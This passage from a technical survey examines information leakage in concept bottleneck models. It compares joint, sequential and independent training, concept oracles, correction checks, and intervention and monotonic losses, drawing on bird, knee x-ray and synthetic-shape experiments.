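The 4.1-point gap on the birds is also partly due to the inputs to f, since only the joint f took logits. When Koh and colleagues trained a joint model whose f took probabilities, keeping λ the same, its error was 22.4% instead of 19.9%, which reduced the advantage over independent training to 1.6 points. About 60% of the gap therefore depended on using logits.

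Koh and colleagues suspect that the sigmoid makes optimisation harder. The gradient of the task loss has to pass through the sigmoid to reach g, and the sigmoid multiplies it by p(1 − p), where p is the sigmoid's output. This factor is tiny when p is close to 0 or 1, so the task loss barely changes confident outputs.

Leakage is another possible explanation, since confident logits give joint training more room to encode the label. The two explanations are hard to separate because a sigmoid that weakens the task gradient both slows useful learning and limits how far the task loss can push the outputs. The sequential model also took logits as input and did no better than the independent one, so logits seem to help only when the task loss can shape them, which fits both explanations.

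Furby and colleagues' 2023 results give some support to the optimisation account. When their joint model passed on probabilities instead of logits, species accuracy fell from 78.75% to 75.35% and concept accuracy from 96.12% to 94.87%. If the sigmoid had only reduced leakage, it would not obviously have made the concepts less accurate. However, corrections worked better in Koh and colleagues' joint model when it used probabilities, as one would expect if it leaked less. But those corrections were also simpler, because a user can enter a 0 or 1 directly.

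The size of the remaining gap varies a great deal between studies. The table shows species accuracy with all 112 concepts.

| Study | Independent | Joint, logits | Joint, probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koh and colleagues, λ = 0.01 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 77.6% |
| Furby and colleagues, 2023 | 77.5% | 78.8% | 75.4% |
| Havasi and colleagues, λ = 0.01 | 72.8% | – | 82.1% |

With probabilities, the joint model ranged from 2.2 points worse than the independent one to 9.3 points better. The 2023 figures come from the best of three training runs for each model, so small differences among them may be chance. The joint model with the large advantage in the last row had almost completely lost the concepts, getting all of them right for only 0.1% of photographs. Training can make probabilities carry plenty of label information, so the figure of 1.6 points isn't a general estimate of the gap that remains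 once the input form is the same.

The input form can also make the label predictors look more different than they are. In 2023, Furby and colleagues found that the independent model and the joint model with probabilities gave positive credit only to concepts predicted as present, while the sequential model and the joint model with logits often credited absent ones. Because their label predictor was a single linear layer, the attribution method based credit on each input multiplied by its weight. An absent concept therefore gets almost no credit when its input is a probability near zero, but can get a lot when its input is a logit of −6. The results split exactly by input form, so they probably don't reflect a difference between the training schemes.

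### When concepts are missing

When the concept set is incomplete, independent training loses information that a better encoder or a better form of input can't restore. If two equally common species have the same values for all the remaining concepts, a label predictor f that relies on those values can classify only one of them correctly. A joint model can still distinguish them through leakage.

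In the knee models, the gap in error between independent and joint training was about ten times as large with one finding as with all ten. Margeloiu and colleagues measured errors of 0.44 for independent training and 0.42 for joint training with all ten findings, and average errors of 0.68 and 0.47 with one.

Espinosa Zarlenga varied the number of bird concepts in models that pass on probabilities and found that those with less leakage, such as independent ones, lost more accuracy when concepts were missing. On his 22-concept version of the bird data, which keeps seven of the 28 groups of related concepts, an independent model identified 47.6% of the birds. A model with 500 additional unlabelled units, trained with an extra loss on its predictions after interventions, reached 73.3% with almost the same concept accuracy. Independent training explains only part of that difference, because the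 other model also had a separate route for information that the concepts lacked.

Missing concepts also affect how leaky models compare with the independent model after corrections. With all 112 concepts, every leaky model Espinosa Zarlenga tested became more accurate when given the true concept values, though some improved much less than the independent model. With 22 concepts, several leaky models did not improve at all.

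Insufficient concepts are the other cause that Havasi and colleagues identify for the gap between hard and soft models. To measure it, they define a completeness score

$$\frac{I(Y;C)}{I(Y;C,X)}$$

which is the share of the available information about the label that the concepts supply. A complete concept set has a score of 1.

They then trained models on only some of the concept groups and gave the hard model a side channel of extra yes-or-no units without concept labels. The label predictor still learned from the true values of the named concepts, so the task loss could reach the encoder only through the unlabelled units. With the side channel, the hard model matched the accuracy of a soft joint model. When they averaged out the side channel's contribution, accuracy returned to that of a hard model without one. This supports their explanation that missing information caused the gap. The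 side channel keeps the extra information out of the named concepts' values and lets a user see how much the model depends on that information, but it doesn't make the prediction easier to explain in terms of the named concepts.

On the bird data, the completeness score reached 1 before the concepts had become as useful to f as they could be. Havasi and colleagues explain that some concepts are not visible in every photograph. If belly colour separates two species but the bird is facing away, adding belly colour to the list won't help the model when it works alone. It can still help when a person who has seen the bird from the front supplies the true value.

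## Why good task accuracy can hide leakage

A model that predicts the label more accurately than the true concepts allow must be using other information. But a model can leak without exceeding that limit, because its concept errors may lower accuracy by more than the leakage raises it. On the bird data, the true concepts allow 100% accuracy, so no model can exceed the limit, however much it leaks.

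### The limit set by the true concepts

Margeloiu and colleagues relied on this limit when they compared their single-finding knee models with a concept oracle. The argument starts from a model that doesn't leak, in the sense that its outputs contain nothing about the label beyond the true concepts. Take all the inputs that share one combination of true concept values. The model's predictions may vary within that group, but the variation is unrelated to the label, so some single prediction would do at least as well on average. Choosing the best single prediction for every group gives a label predictor h that uses only the true concepts and is no worse than the model:

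$$I(Y;\hat C\mid C)=0\;\Rightarrow\;\mathbb E\big[L_Y(f(\hat C),Y)\big]\;\ge\;\min_h\,\mathbb E\big[L_Y(h(C),Y)\big]$$

If a model has a lower error than the best possible h, its outputs must therefore carry extra information about the label.

Applying this to real models also requires that the trained oracle be close to the best h and that the difference in error be too large to be due to chance.

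Even then, the conclusion is only about what information the outputs contain, not how it got there. The independent knee models had an error up to 0.05 below the oracle's, although both use the same f and no part of the training rewarded leakage. A margin of that size is therefore weak evidence that a training scheme caused leakage. The joint models' average margin of 0.22 is much stronger evidence.

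### When a leaking model stays within the limit

Margeloiu and colleagues also trained each kind of model with all ten findings. The table sets those errors beside the averages for one finding.

| Model | Average error with one finding | Error with all ten findings |
|---|---|---|
| Joint | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| Sequential | 0.64 | 0.42 |
| Independent | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| Concept oracle | 0.69 | 0.16 |

With one finding, the joint models have much lower error than the oracle. With ten, every model has much higher error than the oracle, so the comparison no longer gives any sign of leakage. Both columns use the same x-rays, training objective and λ. The joint model with ten findings may leak less, since leakage would reduce its error less, but we can't tell from these errors whether it does.

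The oracle improves so much because the ten findings together nearly determine the grade, while the models still make mistakes about the findings. The independent model's squared error is about 0.19 and the oracle's is about 0.03, so joint training would have to remove about 87% of the independent model's error before the comparison could detect leakage.

Comparing joint with independent training doesn't help much to detect leakage here either, because their task performance differs by only 0.02 and the sequential model matches the joint one even though no task gradient reaches its concept predictor g.

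The oracle has an unfair advantage because it receives radiologists' readings, some of which the model may be unable to recover from the image. A closer limit would average the oracle's predictions over the concept values that the image leaves possible. Havasi and colleagues' hard model with linked concepts did roughly this. On their hospital records, it slightly outperformed the best joint model, so the joint model's accuracy there gave no reason to suspect leakage. However, this limit is only as accurate as the encoder's probabilities.

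### Complete concept sets

On the bird data, the true concepts identify the species, and Parisini and colleagues' oracle was right every time. Koh and colleagues' best bottleneck model identified about 80% of the birds. That is about 20 points below the oracle's accuracy, so we can't tell from the comparison how much of the model's accuracy, if any, came from leakage.

Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2026), in *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models*, show how much leakage a complete concept set can hide. They generated images that each contain one shape, described by ten concepts: circle, square or triangle; red, blue or green; small or large; left or right. The task was to sort the images into five classes based on shape and colour. They trained five joint models with soft concepts at each of three values of λ. The last column of the table gives the accuracy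 of the same trained f when it receives the true concept values.

| λ | Task accuracy (%) | Concept accuracy (%) | Task accuracy with true concepts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99.6 | 51.6 | 23.3 |
| 0.1 | 100.0 | 56.6 | 33.8 |
| 1 | 100.0 | 98.5 | 100.0 |

Task accuracy is about the same in all three settings, but at λ = 0.01, f barely beats a random guess among the five classes when given the true concepts. The models with the two lower weights also predict concepts less accurately than an encoder that always answers "absent", which would be right 60% of the time because exactly four of the ten concepts apply to each image.

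Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez call this leakage, but it is leakage only under some definitions. The ten true concepts already determine the class, so the conditional measure that Makonnen and colleagues prefer would be zero for all three settings. Single outputs can still leak under the inequality for single concepts. For instance, if a shape's size has nothing to do with its class, any information about the class in the output for "small" counts as leakage. The experiment shows most clearly that the outputs no longer represented the concepts they were named after, while task accuracy stayed perfect.

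### An oracle that is too weak

The limit is the accuracy of the best possible predictor from the true concepts, but researchers can only measure the accuracy of a predictor they have trained. If that predictor is badly chosen, a model can exceed its accuracy without using any information beyond the concepts.

Suppose the label is positive when exactly one of two findings is present, and all four combinations are equally common. A linear f given the true values can classify at most three of the four correctly, so a linear oracle reaches 75% accuracy. Now suppose the encoder outputs the following.

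| Findings present | Outputs | Sum | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.1 and 0.1 | 0.2 | Negative |
| Only the first | 0.9 and 0.4 | 1.3 | Positive |
| Only the second | 0.4 and 0.9 | 1.3 | Positive |
| Both | 0.6 and 0.6 | 1.2 | Negative |

Every output is on the correct side of 0.5, and the linear rule "positive if the sum exceeds 1.25" is always right. The model scores 25 points higher than its oracle, although the two true findings fully determine both outputs. A label predictor with a hidden layer would have reached 100% from the true values, eliminating the gap.

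This model is still faulty, because information about the second finding has moved into the output for the first. That output takes a different value for each combination, so it determines the label by itself, whereas the true first finding reveals nothing about the label. The linear oracle therefore detects a real fault, but it would be wrong to conclude that the image contained useful information missing from the concept list. In the tasks that Parisini and colleagues built to be unsuitable for a linear label predictor, a comparison with a linear oracle would have confused the two problems in the same way.

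An oracle can also be weak because it had too little training data or was trained badly. With ten graded findings, many combinations of values occur rarely or never in the training set, so the network has few or no examples from which to learn their labels. Researchers can check for this by training several kinds of label predictor on the true concepts and using the accuracy of the best one as the limit.

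### What concept accuracy leaves out

Reporting concept accuracy along with task accuracy is standard practice, and it would have exposed the worst of the coloured-shape models. It doesn't settle the matter, because for yes-or-no concepts it depends only on the thresholded outputs. Let Ĉ_h stand for those zeros and ones. They can be computed from Ĉ, so the information that the outputs carry about the label splits into two parts:

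$$I(\hat C;Y)=I(\hat C_h;Y)+I(\hat C;Y\mid \hat C_h)$$

The last term is the information that the exact values add once we know which side of the threshold they are on, and concept accuracy can't detect it. In the invented bone-spur example, concept accuracy is 100%, but this term accounts for 0.81 of the one bit that the outputs carry about severity.

Ragkousis and Parbhoo define leakage as the information about the label that soft concepts provide and hard concepts don't. Under this definition, computing concept accuracy discards the variation in soft concepts that contains the leaked information.

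Small shifts do change the concept error on graded scores, like those for the knees, because it doesn't involve a threshold, but they change it only slightly. The joint knee model of Koh and colleagues had a concept error of 0.543, compared with 0.527 for the sequential one. If the shifts from the task loss were unrelated to the encoder's other errors, a typical shift of 0.13 on every finding would produce that difference. The rise in error is only 0.016, but shifts of 0.13 across ten findings could give f a good deal of information about the grade.

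Low concept accuracy is a useful warning of leakage, especially when a prediction counts as correct only if every concept is right, as in the bird results of Havasi and colleagues. High concept accuracy is much weaker evidence that leakage is absent. Espinosa Zarlenga also notes that accurate concept predictions alone don't guarantee an effective bottleneck.

### Replacing every output with the true concept

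A more direct check is to replace all the concept outputs with their true values and measure task accuracy again. If f uses each output as an estimate of the named concept, the true values should improve accuracy. If accuracy falls instead, the original outputs must have given f something that the true values don't.

When replacing a model's concept outputs with the true values makes its task predictions worse, the cause is usually leaked information, but there are two other possibilities. The outputs may be on a different scale from the true values, as could have happened in Koh and colleagues' knee model with λ = 0.01. The supposedly true values may also be wrong. If a crowdworker has labelled a red belly rufous, "correcting" the model's output makes it worse.

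A rise in accuracy is harder to interpret because correction removes both the encoder's mistakes, which helps f, and any leaked information, which hurts it. Suppose a model grades 80 of 100 knees correctly, ten of them only because of a leak. After a user corrects every finding, it grades 90 correctly, even though it was leaking before the correction.

Comparing the result with the concept oracle can sometimes uncover such a case. If the oracle grades 95 knees correctly from the same true findings, the model's f has learned a rule that doesn't quite fit the real concepts. Parisini and colleagues measured this shortfall in the experiments on λ. But the comparison misses other cases. In the bone-spur example, an f trained on the four leaking values would probably predict "severe" for an input of 1 and "mild" for an input of 0. After correction it would be right for 75% of knees, the same as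 the oracle, and only the fall from 100% before correction would reveal the leak. Researchers therefore need the model's accuracy before and after correction, as well as the oracle's accuracy.

All three training methods may still look fine on the bird data. With λ = 1, the accuracy of Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez's joint models rose from 70.7% to 99.5% when the label predictor f received the true concepts, so f can use them almost perfectly. But concept errors had lowered accuracy so much that the gain from correcting them would have outweighed the effect of even a large leak.

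### The birds without the majority vote

Much of the trouble with the bird data comes from the majority vote, which gives every photograph of a species the same concept labels. An informal, unreviewed experiment on the same photographs instead used the attribute labels that crowdworkers gave each image, so two photographs of one species can have different labels. Workers also often marked attributes as not visible. The table gives approximate task accuracy on the test photographs.

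| Training scheme | With the model's own concept outputs | With the human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Joint | 70% | 15% |
| Sequential | 40% | 30% |
| Independent | Near 0% | 40% to 50% |

Joint training is far ahead of the other schemes on task accuracy alone. The order reverses when the label predictors are given concept labels assigned by people, and joint training's predictor is then the least accurate.

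Replacing the encoder's estimates with the concept labels also lowered the sequential models' accuracy by about ten points, probably in part because some labels are wrong. A worker may have ticked "brown" for a wing that is clearly black in the photograph, so the encoder's estimate can be more accurate than the label that replaces it. Label errors can't explain why the joint models fell by 55 points, because all three label predictors received the same labels. The joint f evidently depended on properties of the encoder's outputs that the labels lack.

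Without the vote, the limit also becomes informative. An independent f that receives the human labels is a concept oracle, and it scores 40% to 50%, well below the joint models' 70%. Leakage probably explains much of the difference, but not necessarily all of it. The independent models badly overfitted the training photographs, so a better oracle might score higher. The bird's real colours can also give the encoder more information about the species than an unreliable label would. Using that information counts as leakage if the labels are treated as the true concepts, even though the encoder's output may describe the bird more accurately.

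The extra information may go mostly into the outputs for attributes that hardly vary across the dataset, such as those absent from nearly every photograph. In the experiment, the outputs of the joint and sequential models differed most for these attributes, although the strength of this pattern varied from model to model. The output for a rare attribute can rise from 0.01 to 0.2 without affecting concept accuracy.

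### Exchanging encoders between models

Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez propose another check that doesn't need true concept values at test time. They train several models separately on the same concepts, then connect the encoder of one to the label predictor of another. Accuracy should drop little if "red" means red in both models, but the new pair should fail if each encoder has learned an encoding that only its own label predictor can interpret.

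On the coloured shapes, accuracy after the exchange was 100% at λ = 1, 26.1% at λ = 0.1 and 20.5% at λ = 0.01. At the lowest weight, accuracy had a standard deviation of 24.5 points across pairs, presumably because a few codes happened to match. On the birds at λ = 1, the exchange lowered accuracy only from 70.7% to 70.2%.

The bird result doesn't prove that nothing leaked, because two encoders can hide the same information in the same way. In the informal experiment, joint models with equal concept-loss weights could exchange encoders with hardly any loss, even though they performed very badly on the human labels. These models all started from the same network, pretrained on ordinary photographs. When the whole network started from random values instead, the models no longer shared a code. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez also start every encoder from one pretrained network, but their encoders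 for the coloured shapes still developed incompatible codes at low λ. A common start therefore makes shared codes possible but doesn't guarantee them.

Shuffling the order of the true concepts before passing them to the label predictor f tests whether f merely counts how many concepts are present. On the bird dataset, shuffling reduced accuracy to about 0.5%, the level of a random guess among 200 species, so f does depend on which concepts are present. Because the test uses only true concept values, it provides no evidence about what the encoder's outputs contain.

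### Measuring leakage itself

The checks so far infer leakage from accuracy. Parisini and colleagues instead estimate the information in the outputs and define two scores. The concepts-task leakage score is based on how much more each concept output reveals about the label than the true concept does. The interconcept leakage score is based on how much more two outputs reveal about each other than the two true concepts do:

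$$I(\hat C_i;\hat C_j)-I(C_i;C_j)$$

Both scores were near zero for the independently trained hard models and higher for the jointly trained soft and logit models. Testing a soft independent model would separate the effect of the training method from the effect of the output form. Neither score can distinguish a sequential from an independent model with the same encoder.

Those two schemes differ in what f does with the outputs, so a measure has to examine the decision to detect the difference. *Measuring and Addressing Information Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schoen, Abeloos and Herbin, 2025) takes that approach. It describes leakage as occurring when relevant information doesn't support a model's decision. It quantifies this with a score, irrelevant concept contribution, and uses the score to compare bottleneck designs, training strategies and ways of reaching a decision.

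Their main result is that models can match the best image classifiers on commonly used datasets using only relevant concepts that contribute positively to the decision. If so, high accuracy on these datasets doesn't require irrelevant concepts. Schoen and colleagues describe their score as the first direct measure of leakage in these models, although Parisini and colleagues and Makonnen and colleagues had published their own measures some months earlier.

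Even when a relevant concept contributes to a decision, its output may contain information about other features. For example, "black wings" is relevant to identifying a crow, but the model's output for that concept may also vary with the shape of the head. A score for how much concepts contribute therefore complements a score for what information their outputs contain.

### What to report beside task accuracy

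A paper that compares training schemes can make leakage visible with a few additional results:

- the accuracy of the best label predictor trained on the true concepts, and of one with the same design as the model's own f;
- the results of an independent model with the same encoder design and the same form of concept outputs;
- task accuracy for every scheme after replacing all the concept outputs with true values, next to the accuracy before;
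- a leakage score computed from the unrounded outputs, including those of the sequential model;
- λ, whether the concept losses are summed or averaged, and the spread over several random starts.

Most of these need no new data, since training a concept bottleneck model already requires concept labels. The independent model and the oracles require extra training, though training an oracle takes little compute because it doesn't process images.

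If the oracle scores close to 100%, researchers should also repeat the comparison with some concepts removed, so the remaining ones no longer determine the label. For the bird data, researchers can remove attributes until several species have the same ones, or use the labels of individual photographs. The joint model's accuracy can then exceed the maximum that the remaining concepts allow, and the excess gives a first estimate of how much the model leaks.

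## Training objectives between joint and independent

A training objective can also combine joint and independent training, so that the label predictor f learns to handle both predicted and corrected concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga recommends this when the concept set is incomplete, arguing that a model then needs some leakage to be accurate.

### A loss on corrected concepts

His intervention loss is the task loss after setting every concept to its true value. If the model passes on one probability per concept, f then receives the true list c, and the joint objective becomes

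$$\sum_i \Big[L_Y\big(f(g(x_i)),y_i\big)+\lambda\,L_C\big(g(x_i),c_i\big)+\lambda_{\text{int}}\,L_Y\big(f(c_i),y_i\big)\Big]$$

At λ_int = 0, this is ordinary joint training. Dividing the sum by λ_int doesn't change the best f and g. As λ_int grows, the weight on the ordinary task loss in the divided sum shrinks towards zero, while the loss on true concepts keeps its full weight. In the limit, f minimises the sum of L_Y(f(c_i), y_i), which is how independent training defines f.

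Espinosa Zarlenga therefore calls independent training the limit of the intervention loss. For the model above, this is true of f but not of g. The new term doesn't contain g, so g still receives the gradient of the ordinary task loss however large λ_int is.

In the invented dataset, f, trained on true spur values, gives severe arthritis a probability of 0.75 with a spur and 0.25 without one. Suppose that f is a logistic curve between those points, that λ = 1, and that two blurred x-rays each have a 0.7 chance of showing a spur. If the rest of each image lets g distinguish the severe knee from the mild one, the total loss is lowest when g outputs about 0.81 for the severe knee and 0.45 for the mild one. These outputs leak severity, so f predicts both knees correctly. Getting the independent g as well as the independent f requires a very large λ.

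The intervention loss stops f from learning a rule that works only on g's outputs. In the earlier example of two knees with the same narrowing score, f could detect tiny shifts in g's output by raising its slope from 0.5 to 2.5. A slope that steep would give poor predictions for most true narrowing scores, so the intervention loss would penalise it.

### Correcting concepts at random

Some models approximate the intervention loss by giving each concept a probability p of being replaced with its true value during training. Espinosa Zarlenga used p = 0.25 for concept embedding models, which represent each concept as a vector, and p = 0.5 for a related design.

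In a model with one probability per concept, the correction probability p sets where training falls between the joint and independent schemes. At p = 0, f always receives g's outputs, as in joint training. At p = 1, f always receives the true values and the task loss never reaches g, so the two parts are trained independently. For values in between, the task loss reaches each concept output only in the fraction 1 − p of cases where training does not replace that output with the true value. Random correction therefore weakens the task gradient on g, whereas the intervention loss does not.

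The two methods also train f on different inputs. With 22 concepts and p = 0.25, random correction replaces an average of 5.5 predicted values with true ones. If the draws are independent, it replaces all 22 less than once in ten trillion times. So random correction mostly trains f on mixtures of true and predicted values, while the intervention loss uses only complete lists of true values.

Concept embedding models differ in that a correction does not remove what g has encoded. For each concept, g computes one vector for "present" and one for "absent", and f receives a mixture weighted by the predicted probability. A correction selects one of the two vectors. Because g computes both from the input, either can contain information about the label, and the task loss still reaches g after a correction.

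Parisini and colleagues describe a side effect they call alignment leakage. During training, a correction always selects the vector that matches the true concept, so the model can lower its loss by putting more label information in that vector than in the other. Correcting "no spur" to "spur" might then improve the predicted grade because the "present" vector contains more information about the grade, regardless of what the spur implies. They found this effect in the dataset based on three numbers, where it was stronger at high λ and high p, but not in their two image datasets.

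### The case for keeping some leakage

When a concept set is incomplete, preventing leakage lowers accuracy. Espinosa Zarlenga assumes that people will rarely accept a large drop in accuracy for interpretability, and concludes that a practical model needs a way for the information missing from the concepts to reach f. This leaves open whether users can still correct such a model.

He calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. Suppose that the representation of concept i has a part C̄_i that a correction overwrites and a part R_i that it leaves alone, and let R stand for all the parts left alone. The conditions are

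$$\text{Sufficiency:}\quad I(Y;R\mid C)\approx I(Y;X\mid C)$$

$$\text{Localisation:}\quad I(Y;\bar C_i\mid R_i,\hat C_{-i})\approx I(Y;C_i\mid C_{-i})$$

where the subscript −i means all concepts except i. Sufficiency requires the parts that survive a correction to hold everything about the label that the concepts miss. Localisation requires the part that a correction overwrites to add as much information about the label as the true concept would.

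The intervention loss encourages sufficiency. If f is flexible enough and a correction sets the overwritten part to exactly the true concepts, the lowest achievable intervention loss is

$$H(Y\mid C,R)=H(Y\mid C)-I(Y;R\mid C)$$

Training can't change H(Y|C), which is a property of the data, so minimising the loss means maximising I(Y;R|C).

Localisation is harder to train for directly. Espinosa Zarlenga hypothesises that it arises anyway, because neural networks tend to learn simple solutions. When training replaces a concept's output with the true value, f can use that value where it is, which he considers simpler than having g encode the same concept a second time elsewhere. He also notes that the two conditions alone don't make a model respond well to corrections, since that depends on what f has learned.

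A standard concept bottleneck model can't meet the sufficiency condition when concepts are missing. Correcting all its concepts overwrites everything that f receives, so R is empty and I(Y;R|C) is zero. Benign leakage in this sense therefore requires both a different training objective and a different architecture, with vectors or extra units that corrections leave in place.

### Results on the birds with 22 concepts

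His main example is the model with 500 unlabelled units alongside the 22 concept outputs, trained jointly with λ_int = 5. The last column of the table shows how many of the five inputs with the largest weights for each species the model shares, on average, with an independent model.

| Model | Task accuracy | Concept AUC | Shared inputs among the top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 47.61% | 93.90% | 4.45 (between two random starts) |
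| 500 extra units, with intervention loss | 73.31% | 93.65% | 4.31 |
| 500 extra units, without it | – | – | 2.01 |

Only one of the two models has the extra units, so the difference of almost 26 points in task accuracy doesn't isolate the effect of the training scheme. The similar concept AUCs also don't rule out leakage in the concept outputs.

The overlap in weights is better evidence for the intervention loss, because the models with overlaps of 4.31 and 2.01 both have the extra units. With the loss, f gives its largest weights to nearly the same concepts as an independent f does. But the top five weights show little about how much the other inputs matter together. A hundred weights of 0.1 add up to as much as five weights of 2, and an extra unit with a small weight can still have a large effect if its values vary widely.

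Espinosa Zarlenga notes that this model probably uses information from outside the concepts. After several corrections, it is more accurate than the independent model with every concept corrected.

The extra units can also lead f to rely too little on the concepts. On a dataset of 717 kinds of scenes with only about 20 images each, he randomly switched off 75% of these units during training to keep them from memorising the examples and to make f rely more on the concepts.

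In another test, he applied the intervention loss to a network with no concept loss, replacing 22 of its internal units with true concept values. Corrections then improved the network's predictions, and the 22 units predicted their assigned concepts with an average AUC of 80.79%. This is probably because f learns from the true values how to use each unit, and the ordinary task loss then trains g to produce values that suit that use. The same gradient that causes leakage can therefore help g learn about the concepts, provided f also trains on true values.

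### Joint models without extra units

The results for standard joint models are more relevant to the choice of training scheme, but Espinosa Zarlenga reports them mostly as curves. On the bird task with 22 concepts, joint models with soft or logit outputs gained little or nothing from corrections when trained with the usual objective. Adding the intervention loss with λ_int = 10 made them respond better to corrections, often without lowering task or concept accuracy.

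He found a limit to this on a set of animal photographs, using only nine of the 85 available concepts. Joint soft models trained with the intervention loss were more accurate than independent ones before any corrections, but their accuracy fell as he corrected concepts.

Correcting all nine concepts removes any leaked information, so the corrected model can do no better than a concept oracle. If leakage had raised the model's accuracy above the oracle's, the corrections must lower it. A stronger intervention loss can bring the corrected model's accuracy closer to the oracle's but not above it. A standard bottleneck with missing concepts therefore has either lower accuracy from the start or higher accuracy that corrections may reduce.

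### When users correct only some concepts

The intervention loss covers only the case where the user corrects every concept. A model may have hundreds of concepts, and a radiologist is unlikely to check them all. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga, October 2026) examines what happens when the user corrects only some of them.

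They define the harm of correcting a set S of concepts as the average task loss after the correction minus the loss before it. A positive value means that true information made the predictions worse. They prove that sufficiency and localisation don't rule this out. For any tolerance and any amount of harm, there is a case where localisation holds exactly, sufficiency holds within the tolerance, and correcting the concepts causes more than that much harm.

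The proof uses one known concept C and one missing fact U, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The label is C + bU, where b is greater than 1. The encoder gets C wrong with probability p. An extra unit is 1 if U differs from the predicted concept and 0 if they match. The label predictor can then compute U exactly from the extra unit and the predicted concept.

Suppose that b = 10, C = 1 and U = 0, so the label is 1. If the encoder predicts 0 for the concept, the extra unit is also 0, which means that U equals the predicted concept. The model decodes U as 0 and predicts 0, an error of 1. If a user then corrects the concept to 1, the extra unit stays at 0, so the model decodes U as 1 and predicts 11, an error of 10.

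Correction raises the average squared error from p to b²p. A small p brings the example arbitrarily close to sufficiency, and a large b keeps the harm high. With p = 0.001 and b = 100, the extra unit lacks only about 0.01 of the one bit that the concept leaves out, but correction raises the error from 0.001 to 10.

The theorem confirms Espinosa Zarlenga's caveat that the conditions are not enough, and it shows how badly they can fail. But the harm in this example comes from the size of the errors. The same fraction p of predictions is wrong before and after the correction, so accuracy would not change. Training with the intervention loss would also favour a simpler code than the one in the example, because the loss after correction would be zero if the extra unit stored U directly.

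The intervention loss has a clearer weakness with partial corrections. If the encoder misses two findings that always occur together and the user corrects only one, f receives a combination that rarely or never appeared in training. Verghese and colleagues give such unfamiliar inputs as one reason the intervention loss doesn't reliably prevent harm from partial corrections.

### Penalising corrections that do harm

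They therefore add a monotonic loss, which penalises any single correction that makes the prediction worse:

$$L_{\text{mono}}=\mathbb E\Big[\max\big(0,\;\ell_{S\cup\{i\}}-\ell_S\big)\Big]$$

Here ℓ_S is the task loss on one example after correcting the concepts in S, and i is the next concept to correct. If the first correction raises the loss from 0.50 to 0.55 and the second lowers it to 0.40, the first adds a penalty of 0.05 and the second adds none.

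Training samples a few random steps for each batch because there are too many possible sets S to try them all. The monotonic loss updates f and the extra units but sends no gradient into the concept outputs, because the model could otherwise reduce the penalty by distorting its concept predictions.

Verghese and colleagues tested this on the birds, using the labels people gave to individual photographs. They selected 80 incomplete sets of 50 concepts and trained three models with 32 extra units each on every set. They then corrected the concepts in 512 random orders. The table gives averages, and harm is the increase in task loss compared with making no corrections.

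| Added losses | Harm with all concepts corrected | Largest harm with some corrected | Orders with harm at some point | Task accuracy | Concept error (mean squared) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0198 | – | – | 77.94% | 0.1410 |
| Intervention | −0.0019 | 0.0054 | 91.2% | 78.21% | 0.1558 |
| Intervention and monotonic | – | 0.0004 | 51.4% | 78.11% | 0.1461 |

With the intervention loss alone, correcting every concept helped slightly, but in 91.2% of the orders the loss rose above its starting value at some point before the end. The monotonic loss reduced the largest harm by about 93%, but about half of the orders still included some harm. Concept sets that left out more information about the species tended to have more harm of every kind. Both added losses barely changed task accuracy, but concept error stayed higher than in the model with neither.

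A rise of 0.0054 in the task loss is very small. It typically lowers the probability of the right species by about half a percent of its value, for example from 0.600 to 0.597. The count of harmful orders includes any rise above 0.00000001. The benefit is also small, as correcting all 50 concepts lowered the loss by only 0.0019. Either f gets most of its information from the extra units, or errors in the human labels cancel out much of the benefit. In both cases, a user who corrects these concepts has little influence on the prediction.

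Verghese and colleagues checked every order of correcting the concepts in a synthetic experiment with five known concepts. Without the intervention loss or the monotonic loss, 84% of the orders were harmful. With the intervention loss, correcting all the concepts helped on average, but correcting only some of them could still do harm. Adding the monotonic loss reduced the largest harm from partial correction by up to 99.7%. The monotonic loss alone was less effective at preventing harm when all concepts were corrected, so the two losses address different problems. The models in this experiment also all had extra units, so neither experiment shows how a standard joint model would respond to the monotonic loss.

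### Whether responding to corrections is enough

Parisini and colleagues' objection to leakage would still apply if models responded better to corrected concepts. They call a model interpretable if a person can trace its output to the values of meaningful concepts. In their cancer example, a leaking model might recommend different treatments for two patients with the same concept values. The clinician would see no reason for the difference, even if the model responded correctly whenever she changed the tumour grade.

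They consider concept embedding models the clearest case, because such a model can leak heavily and still match the accuracy of a predictor trained on true concepts after every correction. They also cite an earlier experiment on the birds in which these models kept almost the same accuracy after losing up to 90% of their concepts. They conclude that neither concept accuracy nor the response to corrections measures interpretability for such models.

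In their experiments on six synthetic datasets, standard bottleneck models that leaked more about the label tended to lose more accuracy when concepts were corrected, with correlations between 0.54 and 0.84. None of these models was trained with an intervention loss, so the results don't contradict Espinosa Zarlenga's claim that training can weaken this link.

He replies that when concepts are missing, a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions either, so a leaky model's explanation is equally partial and its predictions are more accurate. This treats missing concepts and unexplained predictions as the same problem. An independent model with hard concepts may predict the wrong species because a concept is missing, but its concept values fully determine its prediction, and a user can check how. In a model with 500 unlabelled units, the concept values no longer determine the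 prediction. His reply is stronger for users who mainly want accurate predictions they can improve with corrections than for those who need to know why the model made a prediction.

The two sides also give different practical advice. Parisini and colleagues suggest first training several label predictors on the true concepts. If even the most flexible one isn't accurate enough and no more concept labels are available, they advise against using a concept-based model for that task. They say extra units might help, but only if the model doesn't rely on them too much. They know of no general method for using them safely in high-risk settings.

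*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* changes the joint objective in the opposite direction from Espinosa Zarlenga by adding a penalty on I(Ĉ_j;X|C_j), the information that the unit for concept j carries about the input beyond the concept. In practice, the penalty is a squared error that pulls the unit towards 3 if a yes-or-no concept is present and −3 if it is absent. Two x-rays with the same true finding should then give the unit the same value, even if their grades differ.

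Training also adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each unit, so moving a unit up or down by 0.1 to signal the grade conveys less than 0.01 bits. Without the noise, f could learn to detect even a tiny shift by using a steeper rule.

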